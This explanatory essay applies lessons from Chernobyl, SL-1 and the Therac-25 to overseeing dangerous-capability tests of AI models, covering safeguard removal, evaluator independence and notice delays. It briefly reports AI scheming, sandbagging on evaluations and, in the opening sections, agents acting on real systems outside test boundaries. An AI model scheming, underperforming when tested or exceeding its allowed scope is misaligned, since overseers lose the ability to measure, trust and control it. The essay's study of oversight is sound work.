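# Institutional failures in high-risk technology and their lessons for overseeing AI tests

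## How AI tests are overseen, and what past accidents can show

Accidents with dangerous technology can result from technical faults, such as a cracked seal, a software error or a sticking valve. They can also result from institutional failures, which are problems in how the people responsible for the technology divide up authority, inspection and warning. Inquiries into disasters with nuclear reactors, aircraft, drilling rigs and medical devices have repeatedly found institutional failures, often alongside a mechanical fault that somebody already knew about.

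The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now face similar problems. They test their models for dangerous abilities, and often remove the models' protections to do so. Somebody has to decide who may remove them, who checks the work, who can halt it, and how soon outsiders hear of trouble.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The outside tests listed in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also cover AI self-improvement and scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

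To test hacking ability, testers build a small network of computers that imitates a real one (a cyber range) and hide a piece of text, the flag, inside it. They then instruct an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a long chain of steps, to break in and bring back the flag. According to OpenAI (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test in July 2026 in which agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments. The written instructions identified the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits. For biology tests, OpenAI has asked panels of specialists to work through their own scenarios with a model and score how much its advice would help a beginner.

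The range sits inside a sandbox, a computing environment that testers isolate so that nothing done there affects systems outside it. Testers choose how much to isolate it, and more isolation makes a test safer but less realistic. Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI, intended its exercises to have no internet connection. The UK institute deliberately gave its agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would.

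A safeguard is any device, rule or monitor meant to prevent harm or stop it in progress. In an AI product, safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs) and staff who watch for misuse. These safeguards make it harder to measure what the model can do. If a model scores badly on a hacking test, the testers need to know whether it lacked the ability or merely refused, because someone who steals the model or a determined user may get past the refusal. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that the protections on a released product can hide the full extent of the model's abilities. The result is a false negative, in which testing misses a dangerous ability.

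Testers therefore switch the classifiers off, or use a "helpful-only" model, which its developer has trained to answer any request, even a harmful one. Developers often train for usefulness and refusal at the same time, so no earlier version without safeguards exists. In that case, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), they must make one specially for the test. Testing the model with and without safeguards shows what it could do without them and how much they reduce that ability.

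The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, takes a similar approach. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories are to draw out a model's full ability with the best available methods, including extra computing time, better tools and further training, and to match the skills of likely misusers. Qualified outside evaluators should also get the model versions with the fewest safety measures, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Lowering safeguards is thus an approved part of good testing, but it also makes a test one of the most dangerous times in a model's development and use. Lowered safeguards created a similar danger at Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded during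 a test in 1986. In the summer of 2026, models from more than one developer acted on real systems outside the boundaries of such tests.

### Who runs the tests and who checks them

Testing and overseeing AI models involves three roles. The developer is the company that builds the model and usually also tests it. An evaluator is a person or organization, inside or outside the developer, that tests the model. An overseer is an organization responsible for checking the developer's tests and safeguards on the public's behalf.

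Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that most outside evaluators could only put questions to a model and read the answers, without seeing its internal workings, and that they had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access has since widened in places. After the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work with unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is far more access than a week of questioning a model, but it still depends on the developer's choice to grant it.

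Government bodies differ in what they can demand. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to require information, obtain access to models and order recalls. The UK institute tests models before release, but only under voluntary agreements, and its weaker position showed in the autumn. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In October the minister said that the institute was testing the latest generation again.

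The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Department of Commerce. It receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press story in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The same story makes a comparison with cars, which the US road-safety agency crashes into walls itself, publishing the measurements and using them to set national standards. For AI models, the United States relies on promises. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

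### The three failures, and the terms for them

Accident inquiries keep coming back to three faults:

- One person could switch off a safeguard.
- The inspector depended on the party inspected.
- The people at risk learned of the danger too late to protect themselves.

Engineers have two standard safeguards against one person taking a dangerous step alone. An interlock physically or logically blocks an action until a condition is met, as when a microwave oven will not start with its door open. A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before anyone can take a dangerous step. Either can fail in a way that is hard to see on paper. For example, if the two people who must sign report to the same manager, who wants the job finished by Friday, the same pressure may lead both to approve it. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause, such as shared pressure or shared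 information, defeats several checks at once. When every earlier check has failed, the remaining safeguard is stop authority, the recognised power to halt an operation without first getting the owner's consent.

An overseer can depend on the organization it oversees for money, information, staff or permission to enter the building. At its worst, this dependence becomes regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. Delegated certification, in which a regulator lets the manufacturer's own staff certify the product, is lawful and common and need not end in capture, but it removes some of the independence that an inspector relies on.

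Lateness has parts that one can time separately. Notice delay is the time from a harmful event to the warning of those affected, and it is the sum of three intervals:

notice delay = recognition + escalation + disclosure

Recognition ends when someone at the site understands that harm has occurred. Escalation ends when the news reaches a person with the power to issue a warning, and disclosure ends when the warning reaches the people at risk. Factory workers may notice a leak within minutes, but the notice delay can still be a week if the report waits for a lawyer's review.

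These faults make one another worse. If an inspector knows only what the operator chooses to pass on, nobody outside will know that a safeguard is off or be able to give a warning.

### What accident cases can prove

An inquiry works backwards from a disaster, so it can establish in great detail what happened at one site, but it does not cover the sites where the same arrangement did no harm.

Suppose that 80 of 100 plants let a single supervisor switch off a safeguard, and that 10 plants have accidents, 8 of them among those 80. The arrangement makes no difference in this example, because one in ten plants has an accident with or without it, but inquiries would still find it in 80 per cent of accidents. Now suppose that only 20 plants had the arrangement and that they still had 8 of the 10 accidents. Their accident rate would be 40 per cent, against 2.5 per cent elsewhere, but inquiries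 would again find the arrangement in 80 per cent of accidents. To distinguish the two cases, investigators would need to know how many plants without accidents also had the arrangement, and they rarely have reason to count them.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It reports that some of their writers acknowledge the limits of historical evidence: nobody can rerun history with one decision changed, there is often only a single case, and the surviving record may be slanted.

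Hindsight makes the warnings before an accident look clearer than they were at the time. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman showed at a televised hearing that a rubber seal would fail in the cold. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what disaster research offers to AI, recounts that some people at the US space agency and its contractors had known of the weakness. But to managers at the time, the warnings were a few worries among many, most of which came to nothing, and the shuttle had kept returning safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to treat a departure from the rules as ordinary because nothing bad has followed so far.

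Kroll and colleagues claim that the risks behind the famous catastrophes were well known beforehand, and also that one should generally assume operators made the best judgements they could with the information they had. These claims are slightly in tension, but they can both be true if the people who knew about the risks were not the people who made the decisions. So when a warning was ignored, it helps to ask who had read it, when, and how many similar warnings that person had received that year. If it reached nobody with power, that suggests a fault in escalation, which more courage among leaders would not have fixed.

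Despite these limits, the cases can show how oversight fails and disprove claims that a practice is safe. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker aircraft was sufficient evidence for the same subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner. According to Kroll and colleagues, the system differed in important ways on the airliner, nobody told the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. This case is enough to refute the claim that an inspector can safely rely on the manufacturer's account, and it shows where the check failed. It does not show how often such reliance leads to harm. That frequency hardly matters for an easy precaution, such as a second signature, but it matters a great deal for one that would delay every test by a month. Accident reports alone cannot settle whether that delay is worthwhile.

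Past accidents also allow comparison, because an industry that changes its rules after a disaster has records from before and after the change. Aviation is the usual example. Commercial flying has become much safer over several decades, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) repeats a common view that shared public databases of incidents are responsible for much of the improvement. Those databases also help with the counting problem, because they include many events in which nobody died. But engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same years, and reformers tend to act after an unusually bad period, when the figures would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. The evidence is stronger when one fault disappears after a rule aimed at it while other faults continue as before.

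### How AI testing differs from reactors and aircraft

Private firms build and run airliners and many power reactors, as they do AI systems, but airliners and reactors need a licence. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a public authority has approved it, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a model is ready. Writers often cite the leading role of private companies as a difference between AI and nuclear technology, but the contrast is much stronger with nuclear weapons, which governments built, than with power reactors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, conclude that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and that developers can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

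An aircraft type stays in service for decades, and an inspector's finding about its wing holds for years. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They propose that each finding should state its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. Older industries have had little need for findings that expire this way, so their inspection schedules are a poor guide for AI tests.

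AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety, such as aviation's count of fatal accidents per million flights. Developers have scores on standard tests, but Kroll and colleagues object that these describe one component, while harm arises from the whole arrangement of software, staff and incentives around it. Regulators are in an especially weak position because, as Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, they cannot observe a model's abilities directly and must act on published scores, incident reports and the news. Regulators without their own measure of safety will generally end up relying on the developer's.

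The most fundamental difference is that the hazard in an AI test acts on its own. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent chooses its next step to complete its task, and it may choose one that its testers did not foresee. It may also behave differently because it is being tested, which a reactor cannot do. OpenAI uses the word "sandbagging" for a model intentionally underperforming when it detects an evaluation.

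Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so novel that safety has to start from scratch. They locate the danger in rushed schedules, cultures of "no bad news" and weak internal controls, all of which are familiar in older industries. Their argument is persuasive on these three institutional failures, because people in an AI company answer to managers and deadlines like anyone else. It is weaker on containment, because a barrier designed for a passive hazard may not hold an active one.

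### The nuclear analogy, for and against

Comparisons with nuclear technology dominate this debate. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. A release of radioactive material and a badly behaved AI system with access to critical infrastructure could both do enormous damage before anyone could intervene. The paper also cites research on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima accident, where the style of regulation encouraged officials to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge" while formal procedures continued as usual. Because this failure was organisational, its lesson is not specific to nuclear technology.

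Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Nuclear material is physical and hard to move unnoticed, while anyone can copy a model that its developer has released openly. Making a bomb requires steps that have no peaceful purpose, whereas the same AI system can help to design a medicine or a poison. The AI industry is also spread across many companies, which built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, compared with two built by governments. Finally, they note that nuclear controls were a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI had not caused any mass deaths when they wrote.

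Hatz accepts most of these differences but still defends the analogy. She says scholars use it mainly for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. They use it as a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, and as a source of warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They also use it to make bold proposals respectable, since serious people once made bolder ones. She finds the most optimism in the newest group of works, which deal with domestic safety regulation and borrow ideas from nuclear power and aviation, such as incident reporting and requiring developers to show that risks stay below a set limit.

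That optimism should be discounted, because Hatz included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear domain and made recommendations. Her 43 works therefore largely leave out writers who considered the comparison and abandoned it. As with the inquiry, the sample contains the cases that produced a result.

Much of the disagreement arises because writers have different parts of nuclear history in mind. Klyman and Piliero argue chiefly about weapons and stopping their spread. Their objections are strong there but much weaker against a comparison with running a power station, where the issue is who may disable a protection on a given night and whom the inspector works for. The two writers look to the rules for dangerous biological research, and suggest that keeping the agencies that authorise a laboratory separate from those that can shut it down may be an important step.

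## Chernobyl as a worked example of all three failures

At 01:23 on 26 April 1986, explosions destroyed the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine during a safety test. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died, the authorities evacuated about 135,000 people, and radioactive material spread over much of Europe. All three institutional failures contributed to the disaster or its consequences. The case is useful for learning to look for them because the same panel of experts investigated it twice and revised its conclusions.

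The panel was the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It took a single week to write its first account, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually known as INSAG-1. Its second, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, revised many of the earlier conclusions. INSAG-7 also reprinted a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under N. A. Shteynberg, which had compared the crew's actions with the rules in force that night.

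An investigator can examine such a case by asking three questions:

- Who could switch off which safeguard, and with whose permission?
- Whom did the inspector answer to?
- When did the people at risk learn of the danger?

To answer the first question, an investigator who finds that somebody disconnected a safeguard must also check what the rules allowed at the time and whether the accident would have happened anyway with the safeguard connected. The panel's first account was wrong largely because of mistakes on these two points.

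### The purpose of the test

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep water moving through it. If a station loses its outside electricity supply, diesel generators take over. At Chernobyl they needed more than 60 seconds to reach full speed, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016). The reactor's designers proposed covering the gap with the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops and can generate electricity as it slows.

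The test was meant to show that the slowing turbine could supply enough power for 40 to 50 seconds. Unit 4 had entered service in December 1983 without passing it. Engineers had tried it at Unit 3 in 1982 and again in 1984 and 1985, but the voltage dropped too quickly. In 1986 they wanted to try a new voltage regulator.

Because the managers regarded this as an electrical test, they left it to electrical specialists. According to INSAG-1, the station staff went ahead without the formal approval of their own safety group. The Soviet commission thought the managers had misclassified the test, because it changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with the protection systems. In its view, the reactor's designers and the regulator should both have had to approve such a test, but the regulations did not require the plant to ask them. The managers' classification therefore determined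 how much scrutiny the test received. An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating a test with lowered safeguards as a routine measurement of performance.

### The night of 25 to 26 April

Control rods absorb neutrons, the particles that keep the chain reaction going, so operators slow the reaction by pushing rods in and speed it up by pulling them out. Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, had 211 of them. Its cooling water also absorbed some neutrons. When that water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up and the extra heat made more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient. Hotter fuel slowed the reaction enough to outweigh this effect at high power but not at low power, so the reactor was least stable at low power.

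The crew began reducing power shortly after 01:00 on 25 April. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. By 13:05 the reactor was at half power and they had disconnected one of its two turbines. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency core cooling system, which injects water if a pipe breaks, so it would not start by accident during the test. At the same time the controller of the Kiev power grid asked the station to postpone the test. The reactor ran at half power until 23:10, with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

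At 00:28 on 26 April, as the operator switched from one automatic control system to another, the reactor's power fell to about 30 megawatts. In 1986 the panel blamed the operator for failing to enter an instruction to hold the power level. By 1992 it had heard that there was no operator error as such. The Soviet commission could not identify the cause, and the deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, said that the system had not worked properly.

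After a drop in power, xenon builds up in the fuel. Xenon is a by-product of the reaction, and it holds the reaction down by strongly absorbing neutrons. To raise the power again, the operators had to pull out more and more control rods, and by about 01:00 they had reached only 200 megawatts. They decided to run the test at that level. In 1992 the panel criticized this decision, saying that the operators "did not stop and think" and changed the test conditions on the spot.

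At 01:03 and 01:07 the crew started two more pumps, bringing the total to eight. The core was now full of water only about three degrees below boiling, so a small increase in heat could turn a lot of it into steam. At 01:23:04 they began the test by shutting off steam to the turbine. Four of the pumps slowed with the turbine, and for about half a minute the readings stayed within the expected range.

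At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The commission could not establish why. The button should have stopped the reaction by driving the control rods into the core, but the rods had a design fault. Graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, and when a rod was fully out, about 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so for the first few seconds the rods sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. They also took 18 seconds to go in fully.

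An emergency shutdown is called a scram, so this effect is known as a positive scram. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms signalled a rapid rise in power. Fuel broke apart, steam burst some of the fuel channels, and the pressure lifted the reactor's cover plate, jamming the control rods about halfway down.

### Who could switch off what

The crew could disable some protections by connecting wires to accessible terminals, and the procedures allowed this in certain circumstances. The station's chief engineer could authorise disconnecting the emergency cooling and operating with fewer control rods in the core than the normal minimum. No interlock prevented either step, and no rule required a second authorised person from outside the station to agree.

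The panel first described the crew's actions as a "series of wilful violations of procedure". Six years later, it found that several of those actions had broken no rules and that others had made no difference to the accident.

| What the crew did | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected emergency cooling | Violation, but no part in the explosion | The chief engineer could authorise it and did; no part in the explosion |
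| Ran the reactor at 200 megawatts | Forbidden below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Blocked the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines | A key violation; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power; the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| Changed the limits on steam pressure and water level | Serious violation | The pressure change was allowed; the water-level setting broke a rule, but another limit still worked |
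| Ran eight main pumps | Violation | No rule against eight pumps, though the flow in some was too high |
| Pulled out too many control rods | Violation | Violation, and more dangerous than the crew knew |

In the 1992 volume, the panel accepted that disconnecting the emergency cooling was permissible, while the Soviet commission thought it broke one section of the operating procedures. Both concluded that the disconnection had no effect on the explosion. The panel still criticised the crew for leaving the system disconnected for about 11 hours at half power, since most of that time was not part of the planned test.

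The third row matters most for anyone judging a disabled safeguard. Leaving this shutdown connected might not have saved the reactor, because it would have inserted the same faulty rods. In 1986 it seemed obvious that the reactor would have survived, because the shutdown would have stopped the reaction as the test began. Reconnecting a safeguard doesn't help if the safeguard itself is defective, and the operators did not know that this one was.

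The operators' most damaging step was pulling out the control rods to keep the power up, which removed the reactor's ability to shut down safely. Engineers measured this ability by the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the absorption still available in the core, counted in control rods. The procedures required the crew to shut the reactor down if the margin fell to 15. A calculation made after the accident from data recorded at 01:22:30 put it at 8. Later research found that with a margin of 7, the rods would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds after an emergency shutdown began.

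The crew had no convenient way to see this margin. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk calculated it in a cycle that took 10 to 15 minutes. In 1986 the panel thought that the operators had received a printout showing a dangerously low margin and had carried on regardless. The Soviet commission found that this value was calculated only after the accident, at another power station, and that the control room did not have it.

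A list of safeguards that people can switch off should therefore include routine actions that unintentionally weaken a safeguard. At Chernobyl, the designers could have linked the margin to an alarm and an automatic shutdown. They left it to the operators, who thought the limit was there to keep power evenly spread through the core.

After the accident the Soviet authorities introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection and banned bypassing it while the reactor was at power. A second key would have made a hasty decision harder, but it might not have changed the decision at Chernobyl. The commission pointed out that a whole shift took these actions, not one person. Everyone on the shift lacked the same information about the rods, so a second key holder from the same control room could have made the same mistake for the same reason (a common-cause failure).

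### The story of the reckless operators

The story that careless operators blew up a sound reactor came from the Soviet government. In August 1986 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Blame Rushed Testing at Chernobyl* (1986) reported that, according to an official summary, operators had ignored rules and clear signs of trouble as they rushed to finish the test. Soviet experts then presented their full report to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. Physics Today's *Soviets assess cause of Chernobyl accident* (1986) called it "very frank" but noted how heavily it blamed the staff. In the report, the experts admitted some design weaknesses but left out the effect of the rods. Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged that effect in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it.

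The reactor's designers had known for more than two years before the accident that an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction in some conditions. Tests in late 1983, at the Ignalina station in Lithuania and at Chernobyl Unit 4 itself, revealed the problem, and that December the Kurchatov Institute, which was responsible for the reactor's scientific management, warned about it. In February 1984 the chief designer wrote to the stations, proposing a limit on the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely. Nobody put the limit into the operating procedures or explained the danger to the operators.

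After an accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad in 1975, a government commission recommended a faster emergency shutdown system. The cause of that accident was withheld from the staff at Chernobyl.

The first explanation of the 1986 accident also came largely from people with a stake in it. Valery Legasov, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, worked at the Kurchatov Institute. On 1 May, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, another scientist there, had written to the institute's director, A. P. Alexandrov, attributing the accident to the design of the core. In June, Alexandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council at which, according to the Soviet commission, the causes "were reduced exclusively to personnel errors". The panel had to rely on the Soviet account, and later wrote that its first report would have been different if the delegation had disclosed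 the fault in the rods.

The panel still thought in 1992 that the crew's critical actions had been "most ill judged". It considered the on-the-spot changes to the test the worst of them, and said that the position of the rods would have weakened the emergency shutdown even without the design fault. The commission also found that the crew had let the margin fall below 15 on the morning of 25 April, at a much higher power level, without shutting the reactor down. It assumed that this was deliberate, although the crew had noted in the log that the computer's figure was unreliable.

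But a careful crew could also have had a similar explosion, which is a strong reason to doubt the popular story. The commission described a case in which an automatic system cuts the power of a reactor running normally at full power with a permitted margin of 26. Within about an hour, at 200 to 300 megawatts, xenon could have brought the margin below 15, and shutting the reactor down at that point could have caused an explosion like Chernobyl's. A psychological study found that Chernobyl's staff were much like those at other Soviet plants, so there was little reason to think a different crew would have been safer.

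Some disputes remain. The reactor's design institute calculated that the rods alone could not have done enough damage to start the explosion, and suggested that pump problems or other faults had contributed. The commission rejected this because the institute could not guarantee the accuracy of its methods. Dyatlov, whom a Soviet court sentenced to ten years in prison for his part in the test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the panel was wrong to assume that the high flow of water had helped to make the reactor unstable, and that he had challenged this assumption since 1987. Both he and the design institute had an obvious interest in the answer. The panel doubted that anyone would ever know the final trigger for certain, but thought it enough that nobody had corrected a known fault that could have caused the accident.

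### Whom the inspector answered to

Until 1984, the Soviet nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. The commission wrote that even after that the regulator was not independent, because it belonged to the state authorities that built the stations and generated the electricity. It had no economic means of enforcing its decisions, and too few staff and resources. Other countries also had regulators that were subordinate to the promoters of nuclear power.

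The rules required designers to list every way a reactor departed from the safety regulations, so that the supervisory committee could authorise each one. The commission found that the design of Unit 4 broke nine articles of the regulations, including those on the speed and reliability of the emergency shutdown. Its designers listed no departures, and in 1975 the committee approved their safety report.

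The regulator depended on the designers to tell it where the problems were, which is a subtler kind of dependence than taking orders from a minister. When they listed none, it had nothing to examine. An independent regulator with the same paperwork might also have approved the reactor, unless it had the expertise and legal power to check the design itself. The panel thought a proper independent review would surely have exposed the faults.

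The regulator's weakness also left nobody to resist the demand for electricity. Soviet plants rewarded staff for meeting production targets, and the commission thought that the habit of reaching a goal at all costs had influenced the crew that night. The grid controller delayed the test for nine hours, but the regulator had no part in deciding whether to go ahead with it.

### When people were told

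People at the station recognised the accident almost at once. Fire crews were soon at work, and the news reached Moscow on 26 April, but the first reports did not accurately convey the accident's severity. A specialist team then flew to the site. The table gives the approximate time from the explosion to each warning.

| Event | Moscow time | Hours after the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | 26 April, 01:23 | 0 |
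| Instruction to stay indoors in Pripyat, the town beside the station | 26 April, morning | 5 to 10 |
| Evacuation of Pripyat begins | 27 April | 30 to 36 |
| Radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear station in Sweden | 28 April, morning | about 55 |
| First Soviet public announcement | 28 April, evening | about 68 |

According to INSAG-1, volunteers also went door to door in Pripyat on 26 April with potassium iodide tablets, which help keep radioactive iodine out of the thyroid. These details came from the same delegation that left out the fault in the rods, so they deserve some caution. By the delegation's account, radiation in the town started to rise late on the night of 26 April and reached about 10 millisieverts an hour the next day. At that rate, a person standing outdoors would have received 250 millisieverts, the Soviet threshold for considering evacuation, in about 25 hours.

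The day's delay in evacuating Pripyat had some practical causes. The authorities needed safe routes, vehicles and places to receive people, and the existing plans did not fit the situation. The delay in telling the rest of the world is much harder to excuse. By 27 April, Soviet officials knew enough to evacuate Pripyat, yet they made no public announcement until more than 30 hours after the evacuation began. Swedish technicians discovered the accident from radioactive particles that had travelled more than 1,000 kilometres. In the formula for notice delay, recognition and escalation took hours, and disclosure to other countries took more than two days.

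### The Convention on Early Notification

The IAEA responded quickly. Its director general, Hans Blix, told the Vienna meeting in August that the agency had already drawn up schemes for reporting accidents to other countries, according to Gittus's notes, *IAEA Post Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). States adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, 30 days after three states had agreed to be bound by it.

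The Convention covers accidents at reactors, fuel plants and waste facilities, and in the transport of nuclear material, among other activities. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another country. The government concerned must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It may notify those states directly or through the IAEA. It must then promptly supply the information that other countries need to protect their people, such as the probable cause, the amount and type of material released, the weather and radiation measurements, and update it as the situation develops.

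The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no deadline in hours, and it lets the government of the country where the accident happened judge whether a release could matter to its neighbours. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and a government that reports late faces no fixed penalty. The Convention does not require a government to warn its own population, so it would not have required a warning to the people of Pripyat. It also does not say how quickly the operator of a power station must report to the government, and the first reports from Chernobyl understated the accident at that stage.

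## Controlling who can switch off a safeguard

The chief engineer at Chernobyl could authorise disconnecting the emergency cooling, and the system then stayed off for about 11 hours, mostly for reasons unconnected with the test. Anyone who sets up or judges the oversight of a dangerous test can look for such arrangements beforehand by making a register that lists every safeguard, with four facts beside each:

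- who can lower it, and whose agreement they need
- whether the change leaves a record
- who else sees that record, and how soon
- when the permission ends and the safeguard comes back

Lowering a safeguard includes switching it off, weakening it, bypassing it or dismissing its warnings. The first entry should name everyone who could do any of these in practice, which is often more people than the rules authorise.

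### SL-1: a reactor that one person could start by hand

In the 1950s the US Army wanted small reactors to supply power at remote sites. It named the prototype Stationary Low-Power Reactor Number One, or SL-1 (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). A military crew ran it at a test station in Idaho under a contractor, Combustion Engineering. On the evening of 3 January 1961, three crewmen were reassembling the machinery that moves the control rods. The reactor was shut down, but a sudden surge in its power caused an explosion that killed all three. This was the first fatal accident at an American power reactor.

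The crew had to handle the rods directly during this job. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, lifting a rod three inches was safe, but lifting the central rod alone much further could start a chain reaction. An investigation board set up by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the reactor, estimated that the explosion required a lift of more than about 20 inches at close to the greatest speed a person could manage. The recovery team later found the rod jammed at a position matching a 20-inch withdrawal, according to the *Final Report of SL-1 Recovery Operation, May 1961 thru July 1962*.

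To test whether a person could have done this, investigators built a copy of the reactor top with rods of the same weight and asked men of different strengths to lift one. Most managed it easily. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, the investigators concluded in July 1962 that only lifting by hand fitted the evidence. They never learned why it happened. Rods had been sticking in the weeks before the accident, and the board's best guess, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), was that this one had stuck and then come free while someone was pulling hard on it.

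Other crewmen also told the investigators they had known that removing the central rod would start the reactor, and that they used to joke about pulling it out if the Russians ever came. More training in reactor physics would therefore have added little. The crew lacked a physical stop to hold the rod at a safe height, and the board concluded that one would have prevented the accident it had in mind. The training procedure listed the mechanical steps of the job but did not warn about lifting the rod too far.

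The other entries in the register would have been blank too. Nobody was watching the instruments in the control room. The contractor provided no supervisor on night shifts, because the AEC offices in charge thought doing so would defeat the purpose of learning how an all-military crew coped. In November 1960 the contractor's part-time project manager asked the AEC to confirm this arrangement in writing, but he had received no answer by the time of the accident. Everyone understood that the contractor would supervise unusual work, but lifting the rods counted as routine. The board thought a supervisor might have prevented the accident, though if the rod came up in one quick pull, neither a supervisor nor someone at the instruments would have had time to give a warning.

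SL-1 also lost part of its protection without anyone deciding to remove it. Boron strips, which absorb neutrons and help to limit the reaction, had been deteriorating inside the core. The board found that staff at the contractor and the AEC knew about the strips, the sticking rods and the sparse supervision. Nobody had considered these problems together, and the contractor had not done a complete safety review since February 1959. A register of safeguards should therefore record when someone last checked that each one still works.

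SL-1 was the third recorded accident in which someone had withdrawn a control rod by hand, according to *Accidents and Destructive Tests*, a review of early reactor accidents. The review attributes the repetition partly to the failure to write down the lesson of the earlier cases, so a reactor designed several years after the first accident had the same flaw. After SL-1, the AEC's Robert Wilson told Congress that in new designs, moving a single rod would not be enough to start the reactor, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath*. The AEC also questioned the operators of all 47 licensed reactors about their shutdown procedures and required fully qualified supervisors for maintenance. The design rule is the strongest of these measures because it still works when a crew is tired or a supervisor is absent.

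### Therac-25: the key that continued past errors

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Eleven hospitals used it, and it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the cases from lawsuits and government files.

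The machine treated shallow tumours with an electron beam, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper tumours it used a current about 100 times greater and aimed the beam at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, which a cone-shaped filter evened out. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into place. If the turntable was in the wrong position when the strong beam came on, nothing spread or weakened the beam before it reached the patient.

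The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and separate protective circuits to guard against this. AECL left many of them off the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years. In its March 1983 safety analysis, the company excluded software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

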